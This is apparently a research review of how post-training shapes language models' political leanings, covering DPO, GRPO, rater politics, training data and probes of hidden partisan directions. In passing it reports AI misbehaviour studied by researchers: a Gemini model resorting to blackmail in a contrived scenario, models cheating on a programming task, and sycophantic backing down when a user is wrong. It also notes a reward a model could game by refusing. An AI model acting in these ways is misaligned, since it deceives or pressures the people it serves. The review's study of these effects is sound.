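Researchers who use reinforcement learning to change a model's political position have mostly tried to make it more balanced. In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that a name, place or topic in the prompt could give GPT-2's text a political slant. They tried two ways of reducing it. One rewarded words that were equally distant from typically liberal and typically conservative vocabulary. The other used a classifier trained on news articles, and gave the highest reward to text the classifier rated as equally likely to be liberal or conservative. A limit on KL divergence kept the text close to what GPT-2 would normally write. Liu and colleagues report that both versions reduced bias, according to their own measures and human evaluators, and that the text stayed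 readable. The method wasn't RLHF, because the rewards didn't come from people comparing answers.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used GRPO with an AI judge to reduce what they call covert political bias, where a model treats comparable requests from the two sides differently. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when they asked it to attack Christianity, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined and offered a narrower criticism.

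They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, half for helpfulness and half for balance. For helpfulness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how directly Qwen did what the user asked. For balance, Gemini first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic, then rated each of Qwen's answers from 1 (close to the left-leaning example) to 5 (close to the right-leaning one). A rating of 3 earned the most reward.

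The researchers multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earns nothing however balanced it is. Otherwise, Qwen could have earned a high reward by refusing to answer, since a refusal favors neither side.

| Test | Qwen3-14B before | After training | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tone and framing for both sides | 21% | 62% | 47% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
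| Helpfulness on political requests | 52% | 95% | 88% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The first two tests used the same ideas of balance and helpfulness as the training, so Qwen had an advantage over models that hadn't been trained for them. The researchers reduced this problem by using GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini as the judge. Anthropic's test is stronger evidence because its prompts were quite different from those in training.

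The model's own policy preferences seem to have changed less. When it had to choose between US policy proposals, its choices became more centrist but stayed in the same general range. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of balance depends on Gemini's two example answers. If the left-leaning example is extreme and the right-leaning one mild, the midpoint between them will be left of center, and the model will learn to treat that as neutral.

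GRPO can improve balance even when all of a model's answers are slanted, because it compares them with each other. Suppose four answers about immigration are all one-sided and earn rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the average, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training then makes the least one-sided answer more likely, even though that answer is still slanted.

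Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, argue that GRPO is well suited to reducing bias. They trained Microsoft's Phi-2 on about 21,000 prompts with PPO, GRPO and the IPO variant of DPO. GRPO did best on all three of their bias tests, but the tests covered stereotypes and toxic language, not political opinions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because IPO learned from stored preference pairs while PPO and GRPO used a separate reward model trained on AI judgements.

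### Why DPO is so common in these studies

Most of the studies that trained on opposing political answers used DPO or ORPO. Even *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024), a single-author essay on Marxism and AI, used ORPO to train a model on Marxist text. The main reasons may be cost and convenience. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a study of AI-written news content, points out that reinforcement learning, unlike DPO, requires judging new text at every step. Political text is also often already sorted by party or outlet, which makes it easy to turn into pairs.

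These are the amounts of data behind the main results:

| Study | Method | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Agiza and colleagues | DPO | 2,300 or 2,800 pairs |
| Weeber and colleagues | DPO | 20,000 pairs from 10,000 statements |
| Stammbach and colleagues | ORPO | About 100,000 comments |
| Rozado | SFT | About 14,000 to 34,000 pieces of text |
| Phan and colleagues | GRPO | About 1,000 prompts |

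GRPO's judge scores several answers to each prompt, so the table doesn't show that GRPO needs the least data. The studies also had different goals, and none looked for the smallest dataset that would work.

A fair comparison would use the same preference pairs for every method. Bhatia and colleagues came closest to this in their experiment with pairs designed to favor one side, where the method that moved the models furthest depended partly on the SFT data. Stammbach and colleagues tried ORPO, DPO and RLHF, but dropped the last two because the models "did not pass initial vibes tests". An informal check like this can't show whether the methods were unsuitable or just badly tuned.

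The effect of DPO is also hard to separate from the effect of AI-written data. In *PoliTune*, as in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, one model wrote both answers in each pair. This probably makes training more effective, because the answers are likely to be similar in style and quality and to differ mainly in their politics. In the usual form of RLAIF, an AI judge chooses the better answer, but here the researchers decided in advance which political side would be preferred, and the AI wrote answers to match. The results show that a model can learn a political position from AI-written pairs, but not which position an AI judge would have chosen on its own.

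### Does the change go beyond the training data?

A model trained on agree-or-disagree questions might change only its answers to such questions. To check this, Weeber and colleagues had their models write short opinion pieces on subjects such as privatization and public ownership, and had another model rate the stance of each piece. The left-trained models were the most left-leaning and the right-trained models the least, but nearly all the models still leaned left overall. A developer who looked only at the questionnaire could therefore overestimate how much the right-leaning training had changed the model's writing.

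The reasons in an answer can also differ in political leaning from its stance. In one example from *PoliTune*, a DPO-trained model strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a priority usually associated with the right. It defended this view by citing stagnant wages and the need for a more equitable economy, but a questionnaire would record only its agreement.

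#### Other languages

Weeber and colleagues trained the models only in English but also tested them in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages after training. Llama 3.1 showed one significant difference, on the welfare state, after the right-leaning training.

The models' opinions had also differed little between languages before training, but they could have been separate opinions that happened to be similar. The shift after English-only training is better evidence that the languages share something inside the model. A developer who changes a model's politics in English will therefore probably change its answers to French or German users too. The experiment doesn't show whether training in German would affect English as strongly, or whether the result holds for languages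 such as Arabic or Chinese.

#### Other topics

SFT on one political topic can change a model's answers on many others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation filters. The trained models also moved left or right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 and persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary training data.

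Putting the same examples in the prompt instead of training on them shifted the model in the same direction, but by less. Training also produced much more extreme answers, including some that endorsed political violence or a link between race and IQ. Nothing in the economics data supported such answers, so a developer can't predict a model's new politics just by reading its training examples.

Data with a weaker connection to politics may have no such effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, one trained to prefer coastal teams and the other southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The two models gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, with no clear lean to either side. Both occasionally gave radical answers,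 which the researchers couldn't explain. The two experiments may have had different results because arguments about economics, unlike preferences for sports teams, contain political reasoning that a model can apply elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning on one topic can also affect a model's responses on others. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between outcomes for different groups of people and used its choices to estimate the value it assigned to each group's lives. Before training, it assigned a lower value to the lives of every non-white group than to those of white people. After it was trained to give balanced answers to political requests, the values were much closer to equal.

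There is less evidence about how DPO affects a model's opinions on topics it wasn't trained on. In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, the manifesto sentences and the test statements covered many of the same issues, so the test mainly measured whether opinions carried over to new statements and languages.

### Effects on other abilities

We know little about whether political DPO makes a model worse at other tasks. Neither Agiza and colleagues nor Weeber and colleagues ran a general test of ability. Agiza's team compared examples of the models' writing, and Weeber's team counted how often the models gave a clear answer. The share of clear answers fell after training from 99% to 96% in English and from 98% to 87% in French. Weeber's team suggests that models trained in English may have started answering French questions in English. The figures from before training cover six models and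 those from after it cover only versions of two, so part of the drop could come from the change in models.

The quality of the training text also matters. In *PoliTune*, a version of Mistral trained on left-leaning social media posts described its ideology as libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it". Low-quality posts may have weakened the intended political change and damaged the model's writing.

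Other methods have caused little measured reduction in test performance. The GRPO model in *BiasGRPO* improved on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In the economics experiment by Graham and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. But the same training led to endorsements of political violence, its most harmful effect, which a developer who checked only the math score would have missed.

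## Do raters' politics explain a model's leaning?

Ordinary chat models lean left on many political tests, even though most developers say they want balance. A common explanation is that raters lean left, and that models learn their politics along with their idea of a good answer. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters as a group lean to one side.
2. Their comparisons of answers reflect that leaning.
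3. Training passes the leaning on to the model.
4. Nothing else explains the model's leaning as well.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Raters could lean left without their politics affecting which recipe or summary they prefer, and a model could pick up a leaning from data that no rater ever saw.

### What developers have published about raters

Developers have published some facts about their raters' backgrounds but almost nothing about their politics. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT's contractors a voluntary survey about characteristics such as gender, nationality and age. About half of the raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The 21 earlier OpenAI raters who answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American.

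Anthropic surveyed the 324 US crowdworkers who tried to provoke its models into harmful answers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). White people made up 79% of the group, slightly more than their share of the US population. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Google DeepMind hired only UK residents to judge its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that 81% of them were white and 54% were women.

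None of the published results includes raters' political views, so claims that the raters leaned left are guesses based on their backgrounds. Americans with degrees lean left on average, but that is a poor guide to what a contractor in Bangladesh thinks about American gun laws. The average rater's views may not matter much if a few people do most of the rating, as they did for HH-RLHF.

Raters also don't judge entirely by their own standards. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for agreement with the researchers on how good answers were and which texts were sensitive, a category that included political content. If InstructGPT's labels lean one way, the researchers' views could be part of the reason. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's written guidelines required workers who wrote example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic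 answer. A conservative and a liberal who both follow that instruction may write similar answers.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents human feedback on conversations, with a focus on value-laden and controversial ones. The 550 questions that Bhatia and colleagues used to measure value drift come from this dataset. PRISM includes detailed information about its participants, such as their countries, but not their political alignment, so even this dataset can't show directly whether people on the left and right choose different answers.

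### Do the comparisons reflect raters' politics?

A rater's politics can affect a comparison only if the prompt involves something raters could disagree about. In InstructGPT's reward-model training data, about 7.7% of prompts (roughly 2,500) asked for opinionated content and 1.1% (roughly 370) asked for a moral judgment. A request for an opinion might be about a film, so the number of political prompts was probably much smaller. Even a few political comparisons could have an effect, though, because a reward model can extrapolate from them to many new answers.

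The two answers a rater compares must also differ in their politics. A rater who wants less immigration can't express that preference if both answers support more of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that the usual ways of collecting comparisons can't capture certain preferences for a similar reason. The researchers compared the preferences of 21 language models with those of 15,000 people in five countries, and the models' varied much less, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. If every model in the pool gives similar answers, hiring raters with more varied politics won't help much.

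In many comparisons, the responses differ mainly in presentation. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which examines what people reward in several datasets, found that structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons from public chatbot contests but only 20% of those in PRISM. A rater's politics can matter more in PRISM, but developers who use general chat data are training mostly on non-political differences.

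It isn't clear that left-leaning raters would choose left-leaning answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people evaluated models' answers directly. They perceived a leftward slant in many answers but preferred more neutral ones.

Ali and colleagues provide rare evidence on how raters' judgments differ with political orientation. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Conservatives rated the answers about 28% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for toxicity, stereotypes or helpfulness.

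Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Knowing a rater's politics therefore helps only a little in predicting how they will judge a particular answer. But the prompts were about gender, and political differences might be larger for answers about taxes or immigration.

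#### The political content of OLMo 3's data

Another approach is to look for politics in the training data itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using two language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. These are their results for OLMo 3:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
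|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining set | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Later pretraining set | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 to 1 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 to 1 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 to 1 |

Post-training data contains less political material than pretraining data, but that material is more one-sided. The imbalance toward the left may be larger than measured, because the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles labelled by people. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

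As a check that doesn't rely on a text classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from a list of news outlets with known leanings. In three pretraining sets, 80% to 86% of the political articles matched to these outlets came from left-leaning ones. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning, so the share would be 79% even if every outlet contributed the same number of articles.

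The 4.5 to 1 ratio in OLMo 3's DPO data shows that preference data can be lopsided without human raters, whose politics might otherwise seem to explain it. Ettinger and colleagues made about half of the preference pairs by taking the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. A GPT model judged most of the rest.

We also can't tell from the ratio which way DPO pushes the model, because Ceron and colleagues counted documents and didn't compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones. If the two answers in most pairs express similar values, as they did in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, DPO may move the model little even when most answers lean left. The imbalance in the SFT data is more directly relevant, because SFT trains the model to imitate every answer.

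### Does training pass on raters' politics?

In theory, raters' politics can explain a model's leaning, and a small β even exaggerates the majority's view. To measure the effect in practice, researchers could ask left-wing and right-wing raters to judge the same pairs of responses, train one copy of a model on each set of judgments, and compare the copies' stances.

Ali and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used DPO to train separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, with an equal number of ratings from each group, and repeated the experiment with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about 5 percentage points) higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, but the two did not differ significantly in toxicity.

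The raters' politics affected the models, but the effect was small and limited to the quality the raters had judged. One possible reason is that liberals were stricter about what counted as emotionally aware. Each answer had only about three raters in total, so the two groups' training data also included some different answers.

Other choices in the same project had larger effects. Here a negative number means less toxicity and a positive number means more emotional awareness:

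| Quality | Change in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| Toxicity | All ratings instead of the majority vote | −0.084 |
| Toxicity | DPO instead of GRPO | −0.139 |
| Emotional awareness | Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | +0.049 |
| Emotional awareness | DPO instead of GRPO | +0.055 |

Ali and colleagues found that toxicity depended more on how they handled disagreement among raters and which algorithm they used than on which group did the rating. But they didn't ask the models about policy. A model can respond more warmly to someone's distress without changing its view on immigration, so we don't know whether replacing liberal raters with conservative ones would change a model's political stances.

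#### Raters' opinions and neutral conversations

Raters' opinions might also reach a model indirectly. Perhaps people who support more immigration tend to like a certain tone, and a model that learns the tone also picks up the opinion. In an informal experiment at Stanford, two researchers looked for this effect using PRISM participants from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. They took about 600 preference pairs from each country, all from conversations that weren't meant to be about values or controversies. They then trained four copies of Qwen 2.5 with DPO and tested them on 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys.

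If the models had absorbed their raters' national opinions, each should have matched its own country best. The researchers scored similarity from 0 to 1 and compared each model's score for its own country with its average for the other three:

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| US | +0.022 |
| UK | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

All four differences were within the margin of error. The models matched American and British opinion best whichever country their raters came from, with a similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The American model used slightly more colons and the British one slightly more question marks, but a classifier that tried to tell their writing apart was right only 53% of the time.

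This is weak evidence against the idea. The model had 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 600 pairs may be too few to pass on anything subtle. The experiment also compared countries rather than political camps within a country, where differences of opinion can be larger.

#### Traits that come from the models that wrote the answers

Neutral-looking preference pairs can transmit a trait of the models that generated them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model agreed 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final reinforcement learning stage.

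Nothing in the preference data obviously trains the model to back down when it is right. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with several turns. The researchers found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly back down in any of them.

This happens because of which models wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the matching rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on these pairs, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The ratio between the rates of the two models in each pair explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

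SFT on the chosen answers alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples, including IPO, ORPO and SimPO, had at least as strong an effect as DPO. A model trained this way seems to learn what distinguishes one writer from the other, even when the difference isn't visible in any single pair.

The same mechanism could pass on political opinions. Suppose the large model supports immigration in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%, while the small model is evenly split. The large model supports immigration and the small one opposes it in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5), and the reverse is true in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Among pairs that disagree, the chosen answer, which is always the large model's, supports immigration 60% of the time. Raters who split 60/40 would produce the same labels, but here nobody compares the answers to label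 them. Blank and colleagues didn't measure political opinions, so this remains a prediction.

### When in training does the leaning appear?

If raters caused a model's political leaning, that leaning should appear or grow during preference training on their choices. A leaning present before that training needs another explanation, although the raters could still strengthen it.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained with human feedback matched the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans more closely than base models did. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that more RLHF led models to express stronger political views. Ryan and colleagues later found that post-training brought models closer to public opinion in some countries than in others. These findings are consistent with raters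 influencing models' views, but none of these researchers trained otherwise identical models on ratings from different groups of people.

Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already leaned in the same direction as their post-trained versions. They tested OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia on the same 239 voting-advice statements as Weeber and colleagues, rewording the statements and instructions and sampling 2,160 answers to each statement. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the later versions, for instance towards a larger welfare state and against restrictions on migration. But its stances were weaker, and it had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues. Post-training mostly strengthened the leaning and kept its direction.

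The models' stances also matched their training data. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the data's stances and the model's was about 0.91 for OLMo 3's base version, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. But these correlations can't show which data caused the leaning, because a model's answers would resemble almost any of these datasets, whichever one it had learned from. The stances in the four pretraining sets were correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, and the post-training sets leaned in the same directions.

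#### Base models that look neutral

Bladon and Bent reached nearly the opposite conclusion about favoritism towards countries. They used the forced choices described earlier to compare the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. Six of the base models were close to neutral on China. Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from −0.15 to +2.91, which raised its odds of siding with China about 20-fold. Instructing the chat version to be neutral roughly halved its preference for China.

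In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its maker's nationality. The three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable. The exception was 01.AI's Yi. With only seven models, six matches could easily be chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also considered the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

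Even the Qwen result depends on how the model is tested. When Bladon and Bent let the model explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China only about half the time. Its log-odds still favored China, but by 0.84 instead of 2.91.

The title of Bladon and Bent's paper, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, claims more than their experiment shows. A base model and a chat model differ in SFT, preference training, safety training and the data used for each. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which of these matters. They also can't tell whether a company intended the result. The humans responsible could be raters, but they could equally be staff who chose the prompts or picked the AI model that wrote the answers.

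#### How the findings fit together

These results differ less than they first appear to. Bladon and Bent's six near-neutral base models all scored slightly below zero on China, between −0.73 and −0.15, and the Western companies' post-training pushed their models further in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues similarly found a weak leaning in the base model that becomes stronger later.

Qwen doesn't fit that pattern, because its base version showed no sign of the chat version's preference. Post-training either created the preference or made a hidden one visible. The two projects also asked about different topics, and a model could get its views on welfare mostly from pretraining and its views on China mostly from post-training.

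Work on other traits suggests that there may be no general answer about which stage matters most:

| Research | Models | What it measured | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceron and colleagues | OLMo 3, Falcon 2, Pythia | Policy stances | Mostly in the base model, then stronger after post-training |
| Bladon and Bent | Seven base and chat pairs | Favoritism towards countries | Mostly after post-training |
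| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Safety-related behavior | By the end of SFT |
| Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | Giving in to a user | Mainly during DPO |

The third row comes from an informal update by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team gave the usual SFT to versions of Gemini that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on a programming task, so reinforcement learning apparently changed these behaviors little. The team warned against extending this result to other model families, and none of the tests was political.

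In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team looked for the source of Gemini's tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's SFT prompts, varying only which model had written the answers. Both tendencies appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were OLMo's originals.

For each habit, the team found the most relevant 5% to 10% or so of prompts, such as those where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. If political opinions behave the same way, a developer couldn't make a model neutral just by deleting political examples from its SFT data.

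Rozado suggested in 2024 that many models might lean left because their developers trained them on text written by ChatGPT. He doubted that this could explain every model, since it would be surprising if every developer had used enough of that text. The later experiments make the general idea more plausible, because they show that a model can inherit traits from the models that wrote its training data, but they don't explain where the first model's leaning came from. Raters might have had more influence on that model, since developers relied on them more heavily then.

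A model can also keep biases it had before any rater was involved. In their 2022 work on HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that gender biases in the RLHF-trained models correlated very strongly with those of the original language models. They couldn't tell whether this was a general weakness of RLHF or a result of their particular data. Reward models can also carry leanings from pretraining, so even a model trained on ratings from a politically balanced group might not end up politically balanced.

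### Do harmlessness and honesty lean left?

Another explanation is that the goals of training favor the left, whoever the raters are. Hagendorff (2025) makes this case in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, "harmless" means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. This gives priority to preventing harm and treating people fairly, which liberals emphasize most. Developers' guidelines have no comparable place for loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
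3. "Honest" means following the best evidence and expert consensus. Rejection of that consensus, for example on climate change or vaccines, is more common on the far right.
4. A model that meets these goals will therefore lean left.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the leaning as a defect are arguing against alignment itself. On this view, replacing liberal raters with conservative ones would make little difference if both groups followed the same instructions.

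Some evidence supports this emphasis on goals. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in how toxic they found the answers. *Feedback Forensics* found that people comparing models in public chatbot contests don't particularly favor less harmful answers. If ordinary users don't reward harmlessness on their own, a model's caution probably comes more from its developer's instructions than from raters' personal values.

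But the second step shows only that developers leave out some conservative values, not that the values they keep settle political questions. A rule against insulting immigrants doesn't imply a particular immigration quota. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who believes abortion kills a child could use the principle of harmlessness to argue for a conservative position, so the usual left-leaning result depends partly on how developers define harm.

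The claim about honesty has a similar gap. Experts can establish that humans are warming the climate, but how much a country should pay to prevent this also depends on values. Hagendorff cites reward models that leaned left after Fulay and colleagues trained them on facts, but the cause of that leaning is unknown, and the models didn't lean left on taxes.

Hagendorff also says that political leanings appear to come from post-training rather than pretraining data. He cites Rozado's 2024 paper in support, but Rozado wrote there that he couldn't determine which was responsible. If most base models already lean left, as Ceron and colleagues found, training for harmlessness and honesty can't be the whole explanation, though it could still explain why the leaning grows.

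"Inevitability" is the hardest part of the argument to defend, because models differ so much. When Aldahoul and colleagues compared language models' survey answers with those of American voters, GPT-4o and several others were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was among the most conservative of the models, slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Its developer, Anthropic, pursues the same three goals, so pursuing them doesn't seem to determine how far left a model leans. Grok picked Republicans in most of Convovo's forced choices, which is further evidence against a strict rule, unless one assumes that Grok is less harmless or honest than other models.

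Even if these objections hold, the usual definitions of harmlessness and honesty may push models to the left without determining where they end up. Researchers could test this by training copies of one base model on the same prompts, some for helpfulness alone and some for harmlessness as well, and doing each kind of training once with liberal raters and once with conservative raters. If Hagendorff is right, adding harmlessness should move the models left with both groups of raters. If the raters' politics matter more, the models' leanings should depend mainly on which group rated the answers.

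## Whether training removes opinions or only stops their expression

A model that gives balanced answers about immigration may have no leaning, or it may have one that training stops it from expressing. We can't tell which from its ordinary answers. Suppose two models each give neutral answers 96% of the time. If something disturbs that neutrality, such as further training, and one model then supports immigration half the time while the other supports it nine times in ten, only the second had a leaning that it wasn't expressing.

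A model can also contain information about the Republican and Democratic parties without leaning towards either. To summarize a debate fairly, it has to represent how a typical Republican argument differs from a typical Democratic one. Finding that representation in a model therefore doesn't show that it has a hidden opinion.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined the internal states of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a weighted sum of those numbers. Tam trained probes on the post-trained model's internal states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to predict each author's party.

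The main probe reads layer 18 of 32. Given one random tweet from each party, it scores the Republican one higher about 94% of the time. Its weights define a direction ω, and the partisan score of any internal state h is:

s = h · ω

Positive scores are on the Republican side. The average was 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones.

Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...". The scores varied much less after post-training:

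| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The base model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described the Medicare proposal and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion question. Tam found no partisan stance in any of the post-trained model's 84 answers.

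Tam used a sparse autoencoder to see what made up the partisan direction. This second network rewrites each of the model's internal states as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Five features matched political content, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but inactive in the post-trained model on all 84 prompts.

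Finally, Tam steered both the base and post-trained models by adding a feature's direction to the internal state during text generation. The base model called federal diversity programs "a joke" when steered with the anti-Biden feature and "a moral imperative" when steered with the progressive one. The post-trained model gave a balanced description both times. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from influencing the text.

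### What the scores and features mean

The probe was poorly suited to the base model because it came from the post-trained one. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic without a separate probe. The narrower range after post-training shows that internal states vary less along this direction, but it doesn't show that the base model was four times as partisan.

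Even the post-trained model's scores don't measure its stance. Its answers were balanced, yet their average score of 0.169 is about twice that of a Republican tweet. About two thirds of that average is a constant that comes from the tweets used to build the dictionary. Most of the features' net contribution comes from a single feature that responds to formal text with numbered points and cited sources. That format happened to be more common in Republican tweets, so a model can score as slightly Republican for using it.

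The prompt format might also explain some of the narrowing. The post-trained model's replies read like a chatbot's, so Tam may have given it the prompts in chat format. Every prompt would then have ended with the same markers, which could make the internal states more alike whatever the topic. The narrowing also wasn't specific to politics, since the post-trained model used only 244 different features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 in the base model.

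The inactivity of the five political features in the post-trained model is a smaller change than it sounds. With five features and 84 prompts, there were 420 chances for one to be active, but Tam describes only seven such cases in the base model, and three of those were on prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The features also still exist after post-training, since Tam identified them from the post-trained model's internal states on tweets, where they respond strongly to partisan text.

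#### Is the connection really cut?

An earlier experiment on the same post-trained model suggests that its internal partisan direction can still affect what it writes. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered the model along the whole partisan direction instead of one feature at a time, with pushes 15–30% the size of its internal state. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable when pushed left, but predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and invented a quotation from a Republican congressman when pushed right.

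*The Neutral Mask* cites this result as evidence that the model's neutrality is fragile. But if pushing the model in a suitable direction still produces partisan text, post-training can't have cut the connection completely. It may have weakened the connection, or made the model less responsive to the particular features Tam tested.

The prompts may have differed too. Many of the texts in *The Amplifying Mirror* read like web pages, some with bylines, rather than chatbot replies. If that model received plain text, its neutrality might depend partly on the chat format. Running both kinds of steering in both formats would show whether it does.

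Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that the prompt format can change how post-training appears to affect a model. They studied how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user suggests it. In chat format, post-training seemed to make four of six models more prone to this. In plain text, which the base models could also handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Most of the base models had seemed resistant in chat format only because they rarely answered correctly there, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

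They also found that the parts of the model responsible for following such hints existed before post-training. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format about as often as a fully fine-tuned model. Post-training thus seems to change when and how strongly a model uses an existing mechanism. These were multiple-choice tests, and the mechanism played only a modest role in free-form answers.

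#### A hidden opinion or many voices?

Tam's examples don't point to one political opinion behind the neutral answers. The base model attacked Medicare for All, but it also called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. When the prompt named a conservative think tank or a civil liberties group, the model continued the text in that organization's voice. Post-training seems to have suppressed this tendency to speak for either side.

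The model could still have a leaning that this probe misses. When Tam removed the partisan direction from the post-trained model's internal state, some completions still took a side, opposing Medicare for All but also opposing the repeal of Obamacare. Tam suggests that one direction may not capture everything the model represents about partisanship. A better test for a hidden leaning would disturb the model's neutrality in several ways that favor neither side, and check whether its answers keep shifting toward the same political side.

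### Why the name of the method matters

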